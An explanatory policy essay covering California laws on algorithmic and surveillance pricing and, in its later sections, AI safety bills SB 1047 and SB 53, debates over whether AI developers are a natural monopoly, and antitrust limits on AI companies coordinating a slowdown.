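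The two appeals courts may not disagree about the law. In the Las Vegas case, the plaintiffs had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with one another and did not allege that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with the others. Arnold & Porter therefore considers the rulings largely compatible. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, thought the new ruling might lead to Supreme Court review. In April, the Court had declined to hear the Las Vegas case.

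Katherine Van Dyck of the American Economic Liberties Project called the decision "a warning shot" in *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026). It is an early victory for the plaintiffs, because the judges assumed the allegations were true and made no finding about how the software works. The decision makes AB 325 look a little less necessary, since plaintiffs with detailed allegations can now get past a motion to dismiss under federal law, at least in the Third Circuit. California's law matters more when the software uses only public data, or when plaintiffs have no inside information like the 90 percent figure.

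Gasoline is an early test of the new law. In November 2025, the California Energy Commission (2025) wrote to companies in the gasoline market to alert them to it. The following June, drivers sued Marathon, Circle K and other station operators over their use of the pricing software Kalibrate, which the complaint calls the "central nervous system" of a conspiracy, as Rico (2026) reported. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Using AI to Inflate Prices in California* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the software added as much as 22 cents a gallon.

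The drivers sued only under the Cartwright Act. They cited AB 325's first prohibition as confirmation of what the act had always meant, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. The law's skeptics agree with them on that point. AB 325's easier standard for complaints would help the drivers more, but they filed in federal court, and federal courts generally follow their own procedural rules even for state-law claims. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) calls it an open question whether the new standard applies there. The drivers may therefore be unable to use it, although their case is one of the first to rely on AB 325.

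### The $4.4 trillion figure

Hepner promoted AB 325 in a video after the signing. The transcript, *CA Just Showed How to Resist an Economy Rigged by Monopolies* (Economic Liberties, 2025), cites a McKinsey study as evidence that AI pricing tools could let companies take another $4.4 trillion a year from consumers.

The $4.4 trillion figure matches the top of a range in a 2023 McKinsey report. McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy across 63 uses, according to its summary on the website of the World Economic Forum (2023). These uses include customer service and software development, so the total includes gains from helping engineers write code faster. Gordon and Murray (2023) reported the same range and described it as roughly the size of the British economy. Hepner's claim is wrong because the range is not an estimate of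 higher prices. The video also cited the White House estimate that RealPage's software cost renters $3.8 billion, which does concern pricing but is less than a thousandth as large.

### Surveillance pricing and market power

AB 325 doesn't stop a store from using its own software to charge two customers different prices. In *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on August 4, Hepner called that practice "first and foremost a moral issue" and cited an AELP poll in which about 78 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents supported new laws against it. The press release cited for the poll concerns voters in Colorado, so the result may not hold nationally. Hepner had made the same moral objection on Organized Money, saying that a company that charges you more than your neighbor is deciding that your dollar is worth less.

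Hepner then argued that a seller needs some market power to charge people different prices, because otherwise a customer facing a high price would buy elsewhere. Suppose a store sells an item that costs it $8, and three buyers value it at $12, $15 and $18. The most profitable single price is $15. The buyer who values the item at $12 doesn't buy it, and the store makes $14 from the other two. The buyer who would have paid $18 saves $3, which economists call consumer surplus.

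If the store knows what each person would pay, it can charge $12, $15 and $18. All three now buy, but the store makes $21 and the buyers keep no surplus. If a second store sells the same item at the same cost and has the same information, each store can undercut the other for every customer until the price approaches the $8 cost, and the buyers keep almost all of the $21. The personal data therefore hurts the buyers only when they have no other store to buy from.

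Real competition falls between these extremes. Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou studied it in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024), a theoretical paper that Hepner cites. They found that if nearly everyone in a market buys from some firm, personalized pricing by all the firms tends to lower profits and help consumers. Each firm can offer discounts to its rivals' customers, so each has to compete to keep its own. If many people would otherwise buy nothing, the result reverses and consumers lose. When only some firms have the data, consumers can end up worse off than if every firm personalized prices or none did.

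Hepner told the senators about this last result but not about the case in which consumers gain. The result is still relevant to Hepner's argument about large companies, which can collect data that a new competitor lacks. As further evidence that data protects incumbents, Hepner pointed to the federal search case against Google, in which the judge called the company's data a "critical input." They also cited evidence from the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta that the company showed more ads to users it thought unlikely to leave. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, but a company can treat captive users worse without being a monopolist. Hepner added that smaller firms without such data have a reason to hand their pricing to an outside vendor, which again raises the risk of collusion.

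Hepner also cited a 2017 working paper by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, to show that a firm without personal data may leave market power unused. Dubé and Misra ran pricing experiments with the recruiting site ZipRecruiter, whose customers were businesses. Personalized prices earned the company more than the best single price and reduced customers' total surplus. But more than 60 percent of customers paid less than the single price, so a ban on personalized pricing would have raised the price for most customers even though it protected them as a group.

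These findings fit poorly with Hepner's warning that surveillance pricing will exclude more people from the market and create a "two-tiered economy." In the example, surveillance pricing lets the buyer who can pay only $12 make a purchase. Hepner's related point about fixed prices is more persuasive. A store with one price has to keep it low enough for people who otherwise might not buy, and everyone else benefits. The buyer with $18 to spend pays $15 only because the store wants the $15 buyer's business too.

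### Gaps in existing law

Hepner argues that no existing law covers surveillance pricing well. Antitrust law can apply to collusion, or to a dominant firm that uses data to exclude rivals, but a store can charge two shoppers different prices without doing either. Civil rights law protects people from discrimination by race or religion, but a web browsing history "isn't a protected class," as Hepner noted on Organized Money.

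Privacy law often depends on consent, which a company can get through terms that few customers read. California's privacy act even lets a business vary prices based on the value of a customer's data, as the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) points out.

Hepner thinks consumer protection law, which prohibits deception, suits the problem better. If a seller presents $15 as the going price while other customers pay between $12 and $18, the customer quoted $15 may be misled. But if nobody pays a standard price, a court has no clear benchmark for deciding which offer was deceptive.

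Two California cases could have decided whether general consumer law forbids surveillance pricing. In 2022, seven district attorneys sued Target, alleging that its app raised prices, sometimes by $100, once a shopper's phone was near a store. Target presumably assumed that someone already in the parking lot was unlikely to drive to a competitor. The company settled for $5 million. In a 2015 class action, customers alleged that Farmers Insurance charged more to people its software identified as less likely to leave over a price increase. State insurance rules already treated that practice as unfair discrimination, because a customer's tolerance for high premiums is unrelated to accident risk. Farmers also settled, so neither case produced a ruling on the broader question.

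The Target allegations are also unusually concrete. Hepner described surveillance pricing as "near-ubiquitous," especially online, but much of the evidence concerns what sellers could do. The Federal Trade Commission's example of new parents seeing costlier baby thermometers is an illustration, not a documented sale. The Assembly committee cites the commission's finding that more than 250 businesses had adopted systems that could tailor prices to personal data, but that finding doesn't show how often they did so.

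### The proposed ban and the argument over discounts

Hepner recommended that Congress ban the use of personal information to set prices for individuals or narrow groups, with limited exceptions. Sellers could still advertise discounts for students, seniors or veterans and charge more for a costlier delivery. Loyalty programs could continue if every member received the same terms. Hepner also wanted a clause preserving older consumer and antitrust laws, and suggested that lawmakers let an agency write more detailed rules. Hepner urged Congress to act, saying it "need not wait" and pointing to bills by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Ruben Gallego.

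Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce say bans like this would stop retailers from offering discounts. They are right about some discounts. Suppose the store in the example keeps its $15 price and sends a $3 coupon only to the buyer who can't afford it. That buyer gets the item, the others pay what they paid before, and the store makes $18 instead of $14. Hepner's ban would forbid the coupon if the store used personal data to choose who got it. The store could offer a student discount instead, but that would help only if the buyer were a student.

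Hepner answers that a discount means little when the seller can invent the original price. The same store could raise its list price to $18 and send coupons for $3 and $6 to the other two buyers. Nobody would pay more than the list price, yet the store would again make $21 and leave the buyers with none of the gain. This is a good reason to reject a blanket exemption for "lower prices," as Hepner did.

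A narrower exemption could require a genuine list price. Massachusetts protects sellers who advertise a discount if they made at least 40 percent of their sales in the previous six months at the comparison price. Under that test, the store that sends one coupon would qualify, but the store with the $18 list price would not, because it makes only a third of its sales at that price. On Organized Money, Hepner called the claim that personalized prices benefit consumers in the long run "insidious and bad faith," but the two economics papers cited in Hepner's own testimony give it some support.

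Hepner conceded that a ban would not cover other confusing practices. A store can change its prices by the hour or test random prices on different shoppers without using any personal data. Hepner said the method makes no difference to a customer who pays more than a neighbor.

### The state bills

California lawmakers have tried twice to ban surveillance pricing. AB 446, which Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced in 2025, covered goods and services and would have let consumers sue for up to $12,500 per violation. The Senate narrowed it to grocery stores and left enforcement to public prosecutors, and Ward then shelved it on the Senate floor.

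Ward tried again in 2026 with AB 2564, which applied to retailers in general. It also covered random price differences online, which would close part of the gap Hepner described. But it covered only goods, so it would not apply to Hepner's podcast example of an airline charging more to someone flying home for a funeral. Prosecutors could seek $12,500 per violation, while consumers could sue only for a court order and legal fees. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10–4 before the Judiciary Committee took it up on April 14.

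According to Hepner, no ban on surveillance pricing had become law in the country by August 4. Colorado's legislature had passed a ban that also covered wages, and Hepner called the bill a leading model, but Governor Polis vetoed it. Maryland enacted a law that Hepner called a ban in name only, and he said it weakened the state's older consumer protections.

New York instead requires retailers to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. The notice can alert customers to a practice they would otherwise be unlikely to detect, though it doesn't show whether they are paying more than other people. Hepner traced a June 2026 class action against The Washington Post to the New York law. In the suit, subscribers allege that the newspaper used their personal data to work out how much more each of them would pay.

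## Competition rules and safety rules for AI compared

Like New York's pricing law, California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Passed in 2025, it applies to developers of the most capable AI models. It is an example of safety-focused regulation, which makes these developers assess, disclose or reduce the risk of severe harm. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. Neither Hepner nor AELP appears to have taken a public position on either bill.

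### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered an AI model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

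The state attorney general could sue for damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for later violations. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could still seek a court order.

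Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Senator Scott Wiener's office complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's objection favors laws about particular uses of AI, the kind Hepner works on. But a law about uses does little if someone steals a dangerous model before its release.

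SB 53 requires less. Under the enacted text (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), most duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

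The law doesn't say how safe a model has to be, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An AI company that failed to report a disaster could therefore owe less than the $1.2 million San Francisco could seek from the landlord with 100 apartments.

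### How the four laws differ

| | San Francisco ordinance | AB 325 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Higher rents | Collusive or coerced prices and wages | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who must comply | Landlords and software sellers | Users and distributors of common pricing algorithms | Developers of models costing over $100 million, and large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue |
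| Trigger | Selling or using the software | Conspiracy or coercion | Training, then release | Developing or releasing a model, or a safety incident |
| Who can sue | City Attorney, tenants and tenant groups | Public prosecutors and injured parties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Timing | Before harm | After a conspiracy or coercion | Duties before harm, largest penalties mostly after | Disclosure before harm, reports after incidents |

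Although San Francisco's ordinance and SB 1047 cover different subjects, both set rules in advance. To enforce its ordinance, the city doesn't have to show that a landlord's software raised anyone's rent. The case for acting early is stronger for catastrophic risks, though, because a mass-casualty attack can't be reversed, whereas a court can order a landlord to repay an overcharge.

The biggest practical difference is who can sue. A tenant can enforce the San Francisco ordinance if the City Attorney does nothing, while only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties. People harmed by a model could still sue for negligence. SB 53 also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how the developers it covers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore could not pass a local version of SB 1047, although it did pass a local ban on rent-setting software.

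### The anti-monopoly case for regulating AI developers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies the anti-monopoly approach to the companies that build AI. Hepner is not the source of this argument.

The AI industry can be divided into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications are plentiful, but they depend on a few suppliers. Estimates from 2023 gave Nvidia between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to produce the smallest chips, which sell for up to $200 million each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and some business customers said even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch providers. Few companies can afford to train leading models.

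Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust suits alone can't fix this. A case can take years and usually addresses only one company's conduct. The Supreme Court has also made several kinds of claim hard to win. Suppose a cloud company charges a rival chatbot maker $9 per customer for computing and sells its own chatbot for $10. To match that price, the rival has to cover everything else with $1. In a 2009 case about internet service, the Court rejected a similar complaint because AT&T had no duty to sell to its rivals. A startup may also hesitate to sue the company whose cloud it runs on.

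They therefore favor rules set in advance, like those governments have long used for railroads and utilities. A rule could require a cloud company to charge its own chatbot business and its rivals the same price, or forbid it from owning both businesses. They also argue against waiting for the technology to settle, because the companies would use that time to gain the political power to block regulation.

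### Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that competition among models is strong and will probably stay that way. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. AI looks like one because training a model is expensive and answering another question is cheap, but rivals can catch up at much lower cost. OpenAI put the cost of training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, at over $100 million. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, although that figure left out the cost of earlier research.

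Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later. The leader can charge high prices only until competitors catch up. Goldstein and Salib think this temporary market power may be useful because, like a patent, it rewards investment. They suggest that even if AI proved to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do "nothing, at least for now." The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, also considers the AI market competitive.

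The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib analyze only models, and they agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. Even a company that trains a model for $5 million depends on the chip market.

The main disagreement is over regulating the models themselves. Goldstein and Salib point out that the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) during 2025. This is good but not conclusive evidence of competition, because a company can also sell below cost to drive out rivals before raising prices. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, but attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth.

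Goldstein and Salib do want governments to regulate AI's other dangers, such as its use in making biological weapons. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047.

Cheap imitation helps competition but creates a problem for safety rules. SB 1047 would not have covered a model that cost $5 million to train, however capable it was. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that only new legislation could change the bill's $100 million cost threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

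A test based on performance covers cheap but dangerous models, but it also imposes costs on small companies. Those costs make it more plausible that SB 1047 created "insurmountable barriers to entry," as The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) objected. A test based on cost avoids burdening those companies but doesn't cover their models. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers may someday pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

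### Whether competition makes developers cut corners

Many people who worry about AI safety think competition is part of the danger. Amanda Askell, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described a race to the bottom on safety as "a collective action problem," according to Lawfare. Developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each has a reason not to be.

Suppose two developers split a market worth $100 million, and proper testing costs each of them $10 million. A developer that skips the tests while its rival runs them gets to market first and takes $70 million in sales. Each developer that skips also creates a risk of accidents that costs each company $15 million on average. If both test, each makes $40 million. If only one tests, it makes $5 million and its rival makes $55 million. If both skip, each makes $20 million. Skipping pays better whatever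 the other company does, so both skip and each earns half of what it would if both tested.

A fine of more than $15 million for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice for both companies. A single company that owned the whole market would test without a fine, because the tests cost less than the accidents. This is the best argument for concentration, but it depends on the company bearing the losses from accidents. If most of the victims are strangers, a monopolist may skip the tests too, and dissatisfied customers have no competitor to switch to.

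Narechania and Sitaraman expect competition to improve some kinds of safety, because customers could choose products that are less biased or protect their privacy. This works when customers can notice the harm and bear it themselves. Few people would pay more to make a chatbot less useful to someone else who wants to build a weapon. The argument that competition weakens testing is also about incentives, and doesn't measure how much testing companies have skipped.

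Another risk of concentration is that a few wealthy companies will influence the rules meant to restrain them. After the veto of SB 1047, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor of the bill, blamed the "power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry." The veto is weak evidence of such influence, because some of the bill's critics, including Heritage, thought it would help the largest companies.

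Legislators cut SB 53's penalty, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and let developers keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill regulates, supported it. That could reflect real concern about safety, but SB 53 required relatively little change from Anthropic, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

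Breaking up the largest developers might reduce their political influence, but it would also add competitors to the race to develop AI. Requiring every developer to test its AI systems would slow that race without making any developer less powerful.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation among AI companies

The two developers in the example could also solve their problem by agreeing to test. But antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and AI companies that delayed new models together might charge more for the old ones.

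This became an active dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Four consumers then sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement based on the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers.

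A safety motive may not be much of a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978, a professional society told the Supreme Court that it had barred engineers from bidding on price because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that defendants can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Hepner wanted landlords to remain "independent centers of decision making," a principle that would also count against an agreement between AI developers on release dates, although Hepner was not discussing them.

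Sharing test methods or warnings about attacks is easier to defend, because each company still decides what to sell and when. But employees of some leading developers say their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they don't cooperate more, according to Just Security. General federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors might have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). That April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "nuanced new approaches" but would keep watching for unlawful collaboration, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

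AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse." A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

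The narrower exemption fits the problem better. A broad one would let a few companies decide together how quickly the public gets better AI, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were acting out of caution or for profit. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by requiring every developer to run the same tests, because the companies then don't need an agreement with one another. SB 1047 took a step in that direction. Its March 2024 version also directed the state to set up confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices within the limits of antitrust law.

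### Shared sponsors and public computing

Some groups work on both kinds of law. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and joined AELP in sponsoring AB 325, a competition bill. Wiener also proposed a competition bill in 2026, SB 1074, to stop online platforms worth at least $1 trillion from favoring their own products. It failed in committee on a 3–3 vote (Kleinbrodt, Brass and colleagues, 2026, *California's Push to Rein in Big Tech Falters with BASED Act Defeat*). Competition and safety advocates had already opposed the federal moratorium together.

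SB 1047 itself contained some competition policy. The March 2024 version required developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and forbade unlawful discrimination in access, much like the rules Narechania and Sitaraman favor. Legislators later dropped that requirement but kept CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups cheaper access to computing power.

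SB 53 revived CalCompute, but only as a plan. If the legislature provides money, a 14-member consortium must propose a design by January 1, 2027. A public cluster could reduce startups' dependence on the big cloud companies, but the state would still have to buy chips in a market that Nvidia dominates. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government-run developer could compete with private ones, but they would support a public project with a goal the market neglects. Safety research could be one such goal, and the March 2024 version of SB 1047 listed the safe deployment of large models first among the subjects for CalCompute to study.
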